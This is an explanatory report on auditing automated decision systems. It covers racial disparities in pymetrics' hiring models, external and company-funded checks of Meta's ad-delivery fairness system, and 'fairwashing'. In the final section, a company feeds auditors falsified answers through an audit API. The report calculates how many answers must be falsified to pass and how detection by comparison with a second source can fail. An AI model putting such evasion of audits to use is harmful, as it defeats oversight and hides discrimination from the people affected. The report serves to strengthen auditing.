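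Across all the applications pooled together, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The impact ratio for Black applicants was 52.5 ÷ 58.3, or 0.90, which is above 0.8. This agreed with the company's earlier analysis, which, according to Bommasani and colleagues, reported only aggregate results.

A simple example shows how a pooled ratio can miss a serious disparity.

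| | White applicants selected | Black applicants selected | Black rate ÷ white rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position 1 | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 40 of 100 (40%) | 0.667 |
| Position 2 | 400 of 1,000 (40%) | 176 of 400 (44%) | 1.100 |
| Both positions | 1,000 of 2,000 (50%) | 216 of 500 (43.2%) | 0.864 |

Position 1 falls well short of the four-fifths rule. But only 100 of the 500 Black applicants applied for it. The other 400 applied for a position where they did slightly better than white applicants, so the combined figures largely hide the shortfall in position 1. If Black applicants for position 1 had been selected at the same rate as white applicants, 20 more of them would have gone through.

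Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary of the research, gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. The warehouse recommendations do little to help an applicant who wants to work in finance. Nor do they give the bank that rejected the applicant a defence, since the US guidelines apply to each job separately.

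Pooling can also make a fair system look unfair. Suppose a system selects 60% of applicants for one position and 20% for another, regardless of race. If 80% of white applicants apply for the first position and 20% for the second, and the shares are reversed for Black applicants, the overall selection rates are 52% for white applicants and 28% for Black applicants. The pooled ratio is 0.54, even though both groups are selected at the same rate within each position.

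Bommasani and colleagues call pooling results across a vendor's clients an improper, or at least incomplete, way to apply the four-fifths rule, although official guidance for New York City's audit law appears to allow it. They are right that pooled results are inadequate evidence that individual employers comply with the law. A pooled rate still shows how often a vendor's tools reject people overall, so vendors should publish it alongside the results for each position.

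Pymetrics had already told staff, in a testing guide that Wilson and colleagues quote, to repeat the calculation for every combination of position and location. The aggregate results it published could not show whether each combination had passed.

### Results for individual positions

Small positions can have low impact ratios by chance, so Bommasani and colleagues also required each difference to be statistically significant. For two groups with selection rates s₁ and s₂ and sizes n₁ and n₂, they calculated

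z = (s₁ − s₂) ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)],

where p is the selection rate for both groups combined. A value of at least 1.96 counts as significant at the 5% level. In position 1 above, z is 3.87, so the difference is very unlikely to be chance. If only ten Black people had applied and four had succeeded, the impact ratio would still be 0.667, but z would be just 1.28.

Testing hundreds of positions also produces false alarms. An auditor who runs 1,000 tests at the 5% level can expect about 50 even if there are no real disparities. Bommasani and colleagues therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the significant results to 5%.

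To apply the correction, an auditor ranks the tests from smallest to largest p-value, which is the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if there were no real disparity. With 100 tests, the limit is 0.0005 for the first test and rises by 0.0005 with each rank. The auditor finds the last test that meets its limit, then counts that test and every one before it as significant.

| Group | Positions tested | Adverse impact before correction | Adverse impact after correction | Share of the group's applications that went to the positions in the previous column |
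|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 772 | 136 | 82 (10.62%) | 25.87% |
| Asian | 883 | 75 | 47 (5.32%) | 14.74% |
| Hispanic | 748 | 46 | 6 (0.80%) | 1.56% |
| White | 877 | 17 | 4 (0.46%) | 0.82% |

The share of applications is much higher than the share of positions because some of the affected positions attracted many applicants. The 25.87% for Black applicants represents 39,986 applications, and the 14.74% for Asian applicants represents 115,317. These totals include many applications that the models recommended and others that would have been rejected anyway, so they don't measure how many people the models wrongly rejected. If the models had recommended Black and Asian applicants to these positions at the same rate as the most successful group, they would have recommended about 11,500 more applications from Black applicants and 29,300 more from Asian applicants.

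News reports and summaries sometimes confuse applications with applicants. Stanford HAI, for example, says 26% of Black applicants applied to a position with adverse impact against them, but the paper's figure for applicants is 30.7%.

Pooling by type of job also hid most of the disparities. In management, for example, the overall impact ratio for Black applicants was 0.87, but five of the 34 positions tested showed adverse impact. Sex made much less difference than race, with adverse impact on women in 17 positions and on men in one.

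Bommasani and colleagues also used the records to examine combinations of race and sex, which the code audit had excluded. Among Black women who reported both, 44% of applications went to positions with adverse impact against Black women. For Black men, the figure was 35%. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 26% for all Black applicants, because the benchmark is now the most successful combination of race and sex.

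The correction makes the main results more convincing, but the test still treats the comparison group as if the researchers had chosen it in advance. The four-fifths rule uses whichever group did best, and with several groups to choose from, the best result is partly luck. This makes adverse impact slightly easier to find. Bommasani and colleagues point out that the uncorrected results may be just as relevant to a regulator, which could investigate a single employer rather than hundreds at once.

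Adverse impact in a position does not always violate US law, because an employer may be able to justify the disparity. The researchers had no information on how pymetrics developed its models, so they could not look for less discriminatory alternatives. The data also came from around the world, with London the most common city, so US law may not apply to some of the positions.

#### Why the code audit and the records differ

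The records cannot show why models that should have passed a fairness test produced these disparities. Applicants may have differed from the bias group, as in the example of the former interns. Some clients may have asked for customised models, which the code audit did not cover. Staff may also have made mistakes, or the annual tests may have missed problems. To find out, an auditor would need to match each affected position with its original test results, its actual applicants and any later tests.

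pymetrics has not publicly explained the difference. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*, reports that its owner, Harver, did not respond to a request for comment. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, told the trade publication HR Dive that the results were a surprise because pymetrics had seemed likely to be an example of best practice. Bana added that buyers tend to take an audit at face value. In this case, an employer could have read two accurate reports about pymetrics without learning whether its own model had a disparity.

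### Missing information about race

In 2020, pymetrics told its auditors that over 75% of players completed its optional survey on race and sex. In the later records, race was missing for about 60% of applicants.

Both figures could be correct. Bommasani and colleagues explain that employers decided whether pymetrics could collect this information, so some applicants may never have seen the survey. For instance, if 54% of applicants saw it and 75% of those gave their race, pymetrics would have race data for about 40% of all applicants. An auditor should ask what share of all applicants has usable data, as well as what share of those asked responded.

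Bommasani and colleagues tested only positions where at least 30 applicants had given their race. The missing data left 974 of the 1,746 positions untested for adverse impact on Black applicants. The 10.62% is a share of the 772 positions they tested.

Even 30 applicants are too few to detect most disparities. Suppose a position has 20 white applicants, of whom 12 succeed, and ten Black applicants. The difference would be statistically significant only if two or fewer of the Black applicants succeeded, and correcting for multiple tests would make the requirement stricter. A position could therefore have a large disparity and still show no adverse impact.

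Bommasani and colleagues expect their results to understate the total adverse impact, because some affected people did not give their race and some affected positions went untested. That is reasonable for the number of people affected, but the percentages are less certain, since adverse impact could be more or less common in the untested positions than in the tested ones.

People who chose to give their race may also differ from those who did not. Wilson and colleagues reviewed an internal pymetrics study of this, based on four clients and about 40,000 people. It found that people were more willing to disclose their race and sex to pymetrics than to the employer, and that this held across groups. This is mildly reassuring, but four clients may not represent all 156 employers in the later data.

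### The agreement that allowed the larger study

The Stanford group published the agreement that gave it access to the data. pymetrics could review a paper for 30 days before publication and remove confidential information, but it could not veto or rewrite the findings. It could also ask for a delay of up to 30 more days to file a patent. If the results were negative, the company could start fixing the problems and have the researchers describe its efforts in the paper.

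The agreement also let the researchers choose their own measures. Its main subject was whether pymetrics' models consistently favoured or rejected the same people, but it also allowed "various group-level analyses". The contract for the 2020 audit, by contrast, limited the auditors to claims that pymetrics had already made about its process. The broader wording allowed Bommasani and colleagues to test positions separately and include combinations of race and sex.

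The researchers' access to the data was less secure than their right to publish. Either side could end the agreement with 30 days' notice, after which the researchers would have had to stop using the data. Access ran until the end of 2025, and they had to delete the data within 24 hours of that date. They could not share it without the company's consent. Other researchers can check the published calculations but need the company's cooperation to repeat the study from the original records.

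### What fictitious applications can and can't show

Outsiders can study hiring without such an agreement. The economists Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies between October 2019 and April 2021, then recorded which applicants heard back. Bommasani and colleagues, who reanalysed the data, report that the study found discrimination against distinctively Black names in 7% of positions.

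This is not directly comparable with the 10.62% for pymetrics. Kline and colleagues tested whether a name changed an employer's response to similar applicants for entry-level jobs. Bommasani and colleagues measured how often models recommended real applicants from different groups for jobs up to director level. The table compares what each kind of study could establish.

| Question | Code audit | Pooled company figures | Application records | Fictitious applications |
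|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did pymetrics build in the checks it had promised? | Yes, in its standard process | No | No | No |
| Did a model recommend real applicants for a particular job at different rates? | No | No | Yes, if enough of them gave their race | No |
| Does an applicant's name affect whether an employer responds? | No | No | No | Yes |
| Do several employers reject the same people? | No | No | Yes, at the screening stage | Only for invented applicants |
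| Could the rejected applicants have done the job? | No | No | No | No |

Pymetrics' models used only game results and, like the employment-gap tool described earlier, ignored names, so changing the names on applications would not have revealed the models' disparities. An outsider could recruit real people from different groups to play the games, but would need many of them and would see only the employer's response, not the score.

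Fictitious applications also have an advantage over the pymetrics records because they capture the employer's response. Bommasani and colleagues knew whom the models recommended but not whom the employers interviewed or hired. A recruiter could have reduced the disparity or made it worse when choosing among the recommended applicants. However, Kline and colleagues could not tell whether software or a person had rejected an application, and the companies in their study probably used both.

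#### Following people from one employer to another

Researchers could use the pymetrics records to check whether applicants who failed at one employer also failed at others. This could easily happen, because pymetrics stored game results and reused them for up to 330 days. In 42 cases, different employers used the same model, so an applicant to both would receive the same score twice.

Among people who applied to four positions, the models rejected 10% for all four. If the models had rejected 41.8% of applicants for each position, the average in the data, and the decisions had been unrelated, the figure would have been about 3%. Bommasani and colleagues calculated the expected figures from each position's own rejection rate, and found more repeated rejections than expected for every number of applications they examined. Only 522 people applied to exactly ten positions, and the models rejected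 4% of them, about 21 people, for all ten.

The researchers then asked pymetrics to run 495 of its models on a random sample of applicants, and received results for 939 people. At least 52 models recommended each person, but some people would have needed to apply widely to find one that accepted them. The researchers estimated that people would need to apply to 25 positions to reduce their chance of being rejected by all of them below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions were unrelated.

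In the data from Kline and colleagues, repeated rejections were about as common as they would be if employers had decided independently. Bommasani and colleagues take this as a sign that the pattern at pymetrics may come from many employers using one vendor. But the fictitious résumés were designed to be equally appealing, which gave employers little reason to reject the same ones. Real applicants differ in ability, so even employers with separate screening tools would often reject the same people. A better comparison would follow real applicants across employers that use different vendors, which would require records from several companies.

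## Meta's ad delivery, audited from outside and from company reports

In 2022, Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, agreed to change how it delivers housing ads in the United States so that they would reach men and women, and people of different races, more evenly. Guidehouse, a consultancy that Meta pays, has checked the results using Meta's figures on its housing ads and found that Meta met all its targets. Academic researchers, who checked the results by buying ads, found that the new system made audiences more balanced but that ads reached fewer people for the same money. They also found that the system improved balance much less when an ad was labelled as a job or credit ad.

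### From paired ads to a settlement

An advertiser on Facebook chooses who is eligible to see an ad, and Meta's software selects which of those people see it. This second step, called ad delivery, can favour one group even if the advertiser chose a balanced audience.

In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025), Imana, Shen and colleagues credit Muhammad Ali, Piotr Sapiezynski and colleagues with the first method for isolating Meta's part in determining who sees an ad, published in 2019. In a typical version, an auditor runs two ads at the same time, with the same budget and audience, that differ only in what they advertise. Suppose Meta shows an ad for one job mostly to men and an ad for another mostly to women. The auditor's targeting cannot explain the difference, because it was the same for both ads. Competition from other advertisers cannot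 explain it either, because both ads were competing for the same people at the same time.

Ali and colleagues found that Meta's ad delivery was skewed by sex and race. In 2021, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann used paired ads to show that skewed delivery of job ads may break discrimination law. *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (2024) extended the method to education ads.

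The legal case against Meta began before the first paired-ad study appeared. ProPublica reported on the potential for discrimination in Facebook's ads in 2016, and the US housing department filed a complaint in August 2018. But these studies showed that restricting advertisers would not be enough. In a 2019 settlement with the National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil rights group, Meta limited the targeting options for housing ads and modified a tool that finds users who resemble an advertiser's existing customers. Sapiezynski and colleagues later tested the modified tool and found it was still biased.

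The Justice Department sued Meta in June 2022 and filed a settlement the same day. Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, stopped offering the modified tool for housing ads and promised to build a system to reduce disparities in delivery. The department alleged a violation, Meta denied it, and the agreement makes no finding of liability. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) overstates the outcome by saying that the department found a violation.

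### How the Variance Reduction System works

Meta named its new system the Variance Reduction System (VRS). "Variance" here means how far an ad's actual audience differs from a baseline for the people who could have seen it, not the usual statistical quantity.

The calculation counts impressions, meaning the number of times Meta shows an ad. The eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen at least one ad of any kind on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. For each group,

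eligible ratio = the group's impressions of all ads in the past 30 days ÷ the eligible audience's impressions of all ads in the past 30 days,

delivery ratio = the group's impressions of this ad ÷ all impressions of this ad, and

variance = ½ × the sum of |eligible ratio − delivery ratio| over all groups.

Suppose 10,000 men and 10,000 women are eligible to see an ad for a flat. In the past 30 days, the men saw 6 million ads and the women saw 4 million, so the eligible ratios are 0.60 and 0.40. Meta then shows the ad for the flat 1,440 times to men and 560 times to women, which gives delivery ratios of 0.72 and 0.28. The variance is ½ × (0.12 + 0.12) = 0.12, or 12%. To match the eligible ratios, Meta would have to move 12% of the impressions, or 240, from men to women.

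In this example, women make up half of the eligible audience, but their baseline is 40% because they had previously seen fewer ads. They may spend less time on Facebook, but earlier bias in delivery could also have lowered the baseline. In *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, an explainer from the US advocacy group Upturn, Ebadolahi (2025) calls for fairness goals that do not depend on past delivery.

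Meta takes users' sex from their profiles. It uses their surnames and postcodes to sort them by race into four groups: African American, Hispanic, white and other.

#### Adjusting the bids

Whenever a user could see an ad, Meta runs an automatic auction between the ads competing for that user. It ranks them by

total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score.

The estimated action rate is Meta's prediction of how likely the user is to take the action the advertiser wants, such as clicking on the ad. The advertiser usually sets only a total budget, and Meta chooses each bid.

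VRS changes the bid. Suppose the ad for the flat has a bid of $2, an estimated action rate of 0.05 for a particular woman and a quality score of 0.02, so its total value is 0.12. It would lose to a rival ad with a value of 0.14. If too few women have seen the ad for the flat, VRS might multiply the bid by 1.5, which raises the total value to 0.17 and wins the auction. VRS can also lower bids for a group that has seen the ad too often. The advertiser does not see these adjustments or what they cost.

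The part of VRS that chooses the direction of each adjustment receives the ad's latest variance and a numerical summary of the user, but not the user's sex or race. It has learned from past data which adjustment is likely to reduce the variance. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* points out that, if this works, the effect is the same as using sex and race directly.

#### The targets

Meta's targets are for coverage, the percentage of housing ads whose variance is no higher than 5% or 10%, so not every ad has to meet these limits. The targets rose in stages during 2023. The table shows the final targets and the results for May to August 2024 from Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024).

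| Variance | Ads with at least 300 impressions: target | Result | Ads with more than 1,000 impressions: target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, up to 10% | 90.2% | 93.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, up to 5% | 78.3% | 86.3% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Race, up to 10% | 80.1% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Race, up to 5% | 56.8% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta's margin had grown since the last four months of 2023, when, according to Guidehouse, 81.3% of ads with at least 300 impressions had a variance by race of 10% or less.

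### What the official reviewer checked

Meta proposed Guidehouse as the reviewer, and the Justice Department agreed. The settlement barred any reviewer that had worked on the case for either party, and required the reviewer to disclose any other work for the parties in the previous five years.

Every four months, Meta sent Guidehouse a row of data for each housing ad with at least 300 impressions. Each row listed the ad's dates, the baseline and actual impressions for each group, and Meta's calculated variance. Guidehouse recalculated the variances and the coverage. All eight of its coverage figures for May to August 2024 matched Meta's.

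That rules out a mistake in the arithmetic, but not in the counts. If Meta had recorded the impressions for the flat as 1,200 for men and 800 for women instead of 1,440 and 560, Meta and Guidehouse would both have calculated a variance of zero.

Guidehouse also tested Meta's calculations by creating 10 million fictitious users and 10,000 fictitious housing ads and having Meta process them with the methods it uses for real ads. Meta's estimates of the number of people in each racial group differed from Guidehouse's by at most about 0.02%. This is good evidence that Meta's software estimates race and calculates variance as described. But Meta did not deliver the fictitious ads to anyone, so the test could not show whether Meta counts real impressions correctly.

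The artificial data also showed the effect of the random noise that Meta adds to protect users' privacy. When Meta processed the same data 30 times, the variance of one ad ranged from 3.12% to 14.07%. Across all the ads, the noise changed average coverage by less than 0.6 percentage points. The noise is therefore a much bigger problem when checking a single ad than when checking thousands.

Guidehouse found some inconsistencies in the real data too. For about 1.7% of housing ads, total impressions counted by sex differed from the total counted by race by more than 20%. Meta explained that it could not always determine a user's sex or estimate their race. Guidehouse recalculated coverage as if every ad with a large discrepancy or too small a sample of users had failed, and Meta still met all its targets. The largest fall was in coverage for race at the 10% threshold, from 83.8% to 83.0%.

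Guidehouse did not run test ads, received no cost information, and had no access to data on individual users and impressions. The settlement let Guidehouse, as the reviewer, request more information and let a court settle disputes, but only for information needed to verify the agreed targets. Guidehouse could perhaps have asked for better evidence about impressions, but it would have had a weak case for requesting cost data because none of the targets concern cost.

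Imana and colleagues also criticise Meta for not giving the reviewer the settings for its privacy noise, but this appears to be mistaken, since Guidehouse reports that the agreement on the targets defines those settings. Their objection that Meta's public documentation omits the settings is stronger, because other researchers need them to judge how much the noise could affect the results.

### Problems with the targets

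Meta could meet the targets without giving more people a chance to see housing ads, partly because the targets are based on impressions rather than reach, the number of different people who see an ad. In an example from Imana and colleagues, Meta shows an ad once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman. If the eligible audience is half men and half women, the variance is zero.

Meta could also "level down" by showing an ad less often to one group without showing it more often to the other. Suppose the eligible ratios are both 0.50 and Meta shows an ad 1,200 times to men and 800 times to women, for a variance of 10%. Cutting the men's impressions to 800 would reduce the variance to zero, but the ad would reach no additional women.

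The targets also give every ad equal weight, whether it has 1,000 impressions or a million. Meta could therefore meet them without reducing variance for the largest ads. To estimate the possible effect, Imana and colleagues examined about 33,000 US political ads from 2024, for which Meta publishes figures on spending and impressions. The target for race at the 10% threshold allows 19% of ads with more than 1,000 impressions to exceed that threshold. In the political data, the largest 19% of ads accounted for 78.9% of impressions.

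Imana and colleagues do not show that Meta favours small ads in this way, and housing ads may have a different range of sizes. Guidehouse's results offer weak evidence against this, because coverage was slightly higher for ads with more than 1,000 impressions than for all ads with at least 300. But the category above 1,000 impressions groups an ad with 1,001 impressions with one that has a million. Guidehouse has the number of impressions for each ad, so it could divide the ads into more size groups and publish the coverage for each, much as Imana and colleagues recommend.

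### Testing the system by buying ads

Imana and colleagues wanted to compare how Meta delivered the same ad with and without VRS. They could not do this with real housing ads, because Meta requires advertisers to label them and may reject unlabelled ones. Instead, they used ads for other things and falsely labelled one copy of each as a housing ad. They inferred from public statements by Meta and the Justice Department that this label automatically turns VRS on.

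They chose six ads:

- a hair product, which they expected Meta to show mostly to Black women
- golf, which they expected it to show mostly to white men
- two universities whose ads had shown signs of biased delivery in earlier research
- an insurance product
- a financial product

For each audience, the researchers uploaded the details of 30,000 people from North Carolina's voter records, with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women. Meta doesn't tell advertisers the race of the people who see their ads, but it does report which media market those people are in. The researchers took Black voters from some markets and white voters from others so they could infer viewers' race from location.

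They tested each ad three times for race and three times for sex, making 36 pairs, or 72 ads. Each ad ran for 24 hours on a $20 budget, for a total of $1,440. The ads averaged about 1,500 impressions each, and every one had at least 1,100, above the 300 at which the settlement's targets begin to apply.

#### Did VRS reduce variance?

To calculate variance, the researchers needed the eligible ratios, which only Meta knows, so they estimated these by averaging the delivery ratios of all the ads with VRS. The averages were 42% Black, 58% white, 45% male and 55% female. This method is partly circular because it assumes that VRS was steering the ads towards the correct baseline. But the researchers also estimated how many people from each group Meta had matched to real accounts and got almost the same percentages, which makes the estimate much more credible.

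Variance by race was above 10% in all 18 pairs without VRS. With VRS, it was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. This result is too consistent to be due to chance, and it is the strongest public evidence that VRS works for ads labelled as housing.

VRS had less variance by sex to correct. Even without VRS, variance was below 5% in 15 of 18 pairs (83%), close to the settlement's 84.5% target for ads with more than 1,000 impressions. The comparison is only suggestive because the test ads were not typical housing ads, but meeting a target does not prove that VRS made the difference. A reviewer would also need to know how the same ads would have performed without VRS.

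#### How many people saw the ads, and at what cost?

VRS reduced the number of people each ad reached by an average of 9.82% and raised the cost of reaching 1,000 people by an average of 12.02%. Both figures describe the same effect because the budgets were fixed. For example, if $20 reaches 1,000 people without VRS and 902 with it, the cost per 1,000 people rises from $20 to about $22.

The researchers looked more closely at how each group's exposure to the hair-product ad changed. In four of six experiments, both groups saw less of the ad when VRS was on. In a fifth, one group's exposure fell substantially without a matching increase for the other. Levelling down can therefore happen in practice, but six experiments with one ad are too few to show how common it is. Imana and colleagues later corrected an error in their figures for men, which they say did not affect their conclusions.

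They suggest that Meta could require VRS to keep the total number of impressions from falling, or bear some of the cost itself.

#### Job and credit ads

The settlement covers only housing ads, but Meta voluntarily extended VRS to job and credit ads. Imana and colleagues tested the extension by running the hair-product ad with different labels. Without a label, 60–65% of its impressions went to Black users. With a housing label, the share was 43–44%, close to the estimated baseline of 42%. With a job or credit label, it was 55–60%.

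VRS therefore appears to have been much weaker for job and credit ads, at least for this one product. Meta had not promised to meet the housing targets for job or credit ads, so this doesn't show that it broke an agreement. But an employer who heard that Meta used the same system for job ads could easily have expected the same results as for housing ads.

#### Splitting the budget

Imana and colleagues also tested a simpler way to balance an audience. They ran four $5 ads, aimed separately at Black men, Black women, white men and white women, instead of one $20 ad with VRS. They compared the two methods in 36 experiments, using the same six products.

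In the vast majority of experiments, splitting the budget reached more Black people, more white people, more men and more women than VRS did. It also cost less per person. This is good evidence that fairness does not require the extra cost of VRS.

Splitting the budget would be harder in practice. Equal spending doesn't guarantee equal impressions, and most advertisers don't know the race of everyone in their audience. Meta could split budgets for them, but it would have to infer race, whereas the researchers took it from voter records. Meta would also have to use race and sex openly to decide how to spend an advertiser's money, which it designed VRS to avoid. The researchers present the method as a benchmark for VRS rather than a finished replacement.

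#### Limits of the test ads

Imana and colleagues' main experiment covered 72 small ads in one state, each run for one day. They observed that VRS took a few hours to have an effect, so its results could differ in a campaign that runs for weeks. They measured race only for Black and white users, while the settlement also covers Hispanic users and a combined group for everyone else.

The two ads in each pair also had different audiences, so that they would not bid against each other. One audience may have attracted more competition from other advertisers, which could affect reach and cost. Repeating each test with three audiences reduced this problem but did not remove it. Previous studies had repeated their tests with the regions for Black and white users swapped, to check whether location was affecting the results. Imana and colleagues skipped this step to save money, noting that it had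 made little difference before.

It is also unclear whether the housing label changes anything besides VRS. Both ads in a pair used the same kind of uploaded audience, so Meta's restrictions on targeting housing ads probably don't explain the results. But an outsider cannot turn VRS off while keeping the label, so the experiment measured the effect of the label rather than of VRS alone.

### What each audit could find out

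| | Guidehouse's reviews | Imana and colleagues' experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Ads covered | Housing ads with at least 300 impressions | 72 test ads in the main experiment |
| Source of the impression counts | Figures Meta prepared for the reviewer | Figures Meta gives any advertiser |
| Comparison with and without VRS | No | Yes |
| People reached and cost | No | Yes |
| Job and credit ads | No | One product, with job and credit labels |
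| Racial groups | Four, estimated from surname and postcode | Two, inferred from location using voter records |
| Funding | Meta | Mainly US National Science Foundation grants |
| Can others repeat it? | Only with Meta's data | Yes, by buying ads |

Guidehouse's main advantage was coverage. No outsider could estimate from 72 ads what percentage of all housing ads met the targets, especially without knowing how typical those ads were. But the settlement limited Guidehouse to checking whether Meta met the targets, while Imana and colleagues could ask whether the targets were good.

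The researchers were also more independent of Meta, though not completely. Meta did not pay them or choose their questions, but it supplied their figures for impressions, reach and location. Meta could have misled Guidehouse just by changing a file it prepared for the review, whereas to mislead the researchers it would have had to recognise their ads or give false figures to ordinary customers as well. Neither Guidehouse nor the researchers found evidence that Meta had falsified anything.

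A reviewer could combine the methods by secretly running test ads labelled as housing and checking how they appear in Meta's data. It would need a way to identify its ads in the file and would have to run many of them, because privacy noise can greatly change a single ad's variance. Imana and colleagues recommend adding test ads to official reviews. They also suggest giving reviewers privacy-protected access to the scores that decide ad auctions, as in their earlier design for an audit API.

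In 2023, AlgorithmWatch criticised gaps in the first compliance reports and called for audits fully independent of Meta. Ebadolahi makes similar demands in a later explainer and adds that protection should extend to insurance, education and health care ads, and to characteristics such as disability. The explainer relies on the experiments by Imana and colleagues, two of whom gave feedback on it, so it is not separate evidence about how VRS performs.

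### Meta's response and the end of the settlement

Meta has defended VRS by pointing to the official reviews. In *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023), it said that the reviewer had verified its compliance, and it called the report "another step to help advance fairness and equity in our ads system". The verification reasonably answers doubts about whether Meta met the targets, but it does not address the later findings about reach, cost, and job and credit ads.

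The settlement was due to expire on 27 June 2026, and the U.S. Department of Justice had said that Meta would be under court oversight until then. Unless Meta and the department agreed to extend it, the settlement no longer requires Meta to use VRS, meet the targets or pay for reviews.

There is little public evidence about its final years. The U.S. Department of Justice's web page on the case, last updated in January 2025, lists five reviews, covering January 2023 to August 2024. The settlement called for three reviews a year, which would mean about five more after those. The experiments by Imana and colleagues, published in June 2025, are the most recent outside test described here.

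Meta also had to keep the information it gave the reviewer only until the settlement ended. The Justice Department had the right to request copies, but if it did not, a future auditor may be unable to re-examine the original figures.

The department had promised not to bring another Fair Housing Act case over the same allegations while the settlement was in effect. It could now sue over Meta's more recent conduct, but a case based on unequal effects alone looks unlikely, given the department's opinion that the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines are unconstitutional. If Meta still lets advertisers label their own ads, outside researchers could repeat the 36 paired tests for $1,440, without waiting for a lawsuit, to see whether the housing label still makes a difference.

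## Whether the company's answers to an auditor can be trusted

Guidehouse could confirm Meta's arithmetic but not the impression counts behind it, because Meta supplied them. Auditors have this problem whenever a company supplies the evidence, whether as records, code or answers from an audit API. The pymetrics code audit, for example, relied on the company's good faith. A fairwashing company shows the auditor something fairer than what its users get. Researchers have used mostly mathematics and simulations to work out when an auditor could detect this. They have also found real cases in which a company's data did not match what users saw, but those mismatches do not show that the company meant to deceive anyone.

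### Why one source cannot expose its own falsification

Suppose two employers let an auditor query their hiring software through an audit API. The first employer's software treats men and women equally. The second's rejects far more women, but its API gives the auditor the same answers as the first employer's. The auditor has identical evidence about both employers, so any rule that led her to accuse the second would also lead her to accuse the first. Sending more queries would not help.

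*Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) proves a version of this result. The proof assumes that the company knows which queries come from the auditor and which fairness measure she will use, and that the auditor has no other source of information. The assumption about queries is realistic for an audit API, which only auditors use, but much less so for paired résumés sent through an ordinary careers page.

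An auditor can still work out how many answers a company would have to falsify to pass. Let Y be group A's acceptance rate, m the true impact ratio for group B, and t the threshold. Group B's true acceptance rate is mY, so the system refuses a share 1 − mY of the group. If the company reports a share g of those refusals as acceptances, the auditor sees an acceptance rate of mY + g(1 − mY). Dividing by Y gives the impact ratio she would calculate:

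reported ratio = m + g × (1/Y − m).

Setting this equal to t gives

g = (t − m) ÷ (1/Y − m).

In the earlier hiring example, the software passed 60 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.70. To reach 0.80, the employer would have to report 48 women as passing, which means reporting 6 of the 58 rejected women, or about 10%, as having passed.

The 2026 version of the paper by Garcia Bourrée and colleagues simulates a much larger disparity, with a true ratio of 0.24. If group A's acceptance rate is 50%, the company must reverse 0.56 ÷ 1.76, or 32%, of group B's refusals. With 1,000 people in each group, the system really accepts 500 from group A and 120 from group B, and the company has to report 280 more acceptances from group B. The simulated company also began to pass at about 32%. (The general formula printed in the paper gives a negative share, which is impossible, but the derivation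 in its appendix leads to the formula above.)

A company whose disparity is just over the limit would need to change only a few answers to hide the excess. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, calculate that in an audit of 400 people, half from each group, two changed answers can hide one percentage point of disparity. If one group is much smaller, each changed answer in that group changes the measured disparity more. An auditor therefore makes falsification harder by including equal numbers from each group.

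### Comparing the company's answers with a second source

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues propose comparing the audit API with a source that the company cannot tailor to the auditor, such as the website its customers use. Their "two-source audit" works as follows:

1. The auditor sends queries to the audit API and calculates the impact ratio.
2. She collects a smaller number of outputs from the independent source.
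3. She matches each of these outputs to an answer from the API.
4. She counts the mismatches and compares the total with what she would expect from an honest company.
5. She reports separately whether the API's answers meet the fairness threshold and whether the two sources agree.

The sources will rarely match perfectly, even if the company is honest. For instance, an audit API might have a field for sex while the employer's application form does not. In the simulations, the auditor guessed sex from the last letters of French first names and was right 94.2% of the time. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues treat the remaining 5.8% as the share of mismatches to expect from an honest company.

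In 127 checks, an honest company would produce about seven mismatches on average (127 × 0.058). Under the binomial distribution, it would produce 13 or more only about 3% of the time. An auditor who wants to keep the risk of a false alarm below 5% can therefore raise the alarm at 13 or more mismatches.

If the company has changed a share c of the answers she checks, the chance of a mismatch on each check is

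0.942 × c + 0.058 × (1 − c).

The auditor sees a mismatch if she correctly matches an answer the company changed or incorrectly matches an honest one. The table applies this formula to the two examples.

| Checked answers that the company changed | Average mismatches in 127 checks | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 3% |
| 3% (ratio raised from 0.70 to 0.80, checks spread over everyone) | 11 | 28% |
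| 14% (ratio raised from 0.24 to 0.80, checks spread over everyone) | 23 | Over 99% |
| 32% (ratio raised from 0.24 to 0.80, checks only on people from group B whom the live system refused) | 43 | Over 99.9% |

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues report that 127 checks have only a 70% chance of detecting a company that reverses 32% of refusals in its answers. They say they used this formula, but it gives a chance of more than 99.9% for those values. Spreading the checks over everyone would explain only a small part of the difference. In other simulations, they detected between 37% and 80% of companies that falsified answers, depending on which answers the company changed. The simulations used public datasets rather than a real company's system, so an auditor should recalculate the number of checks for her own case rather than rely on 127.

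The method is much weaker against the smaller disparity, which is more likely in practice. With 94.2% accurate matching, the auditor would need roughly 550 checks for an 80% chance of detecting that 3% of answers had changed. With perfect matching she would need 53, because a single mismatch would show that an answer had changed.

#### The expected mismatch rate

The test also depends on knowing how often an honest company's sources would disagree. If the true rate were 12% instead of 5.8%, an auditor using a threshold of 13 mismatches would accuse an honest company about three times in four.

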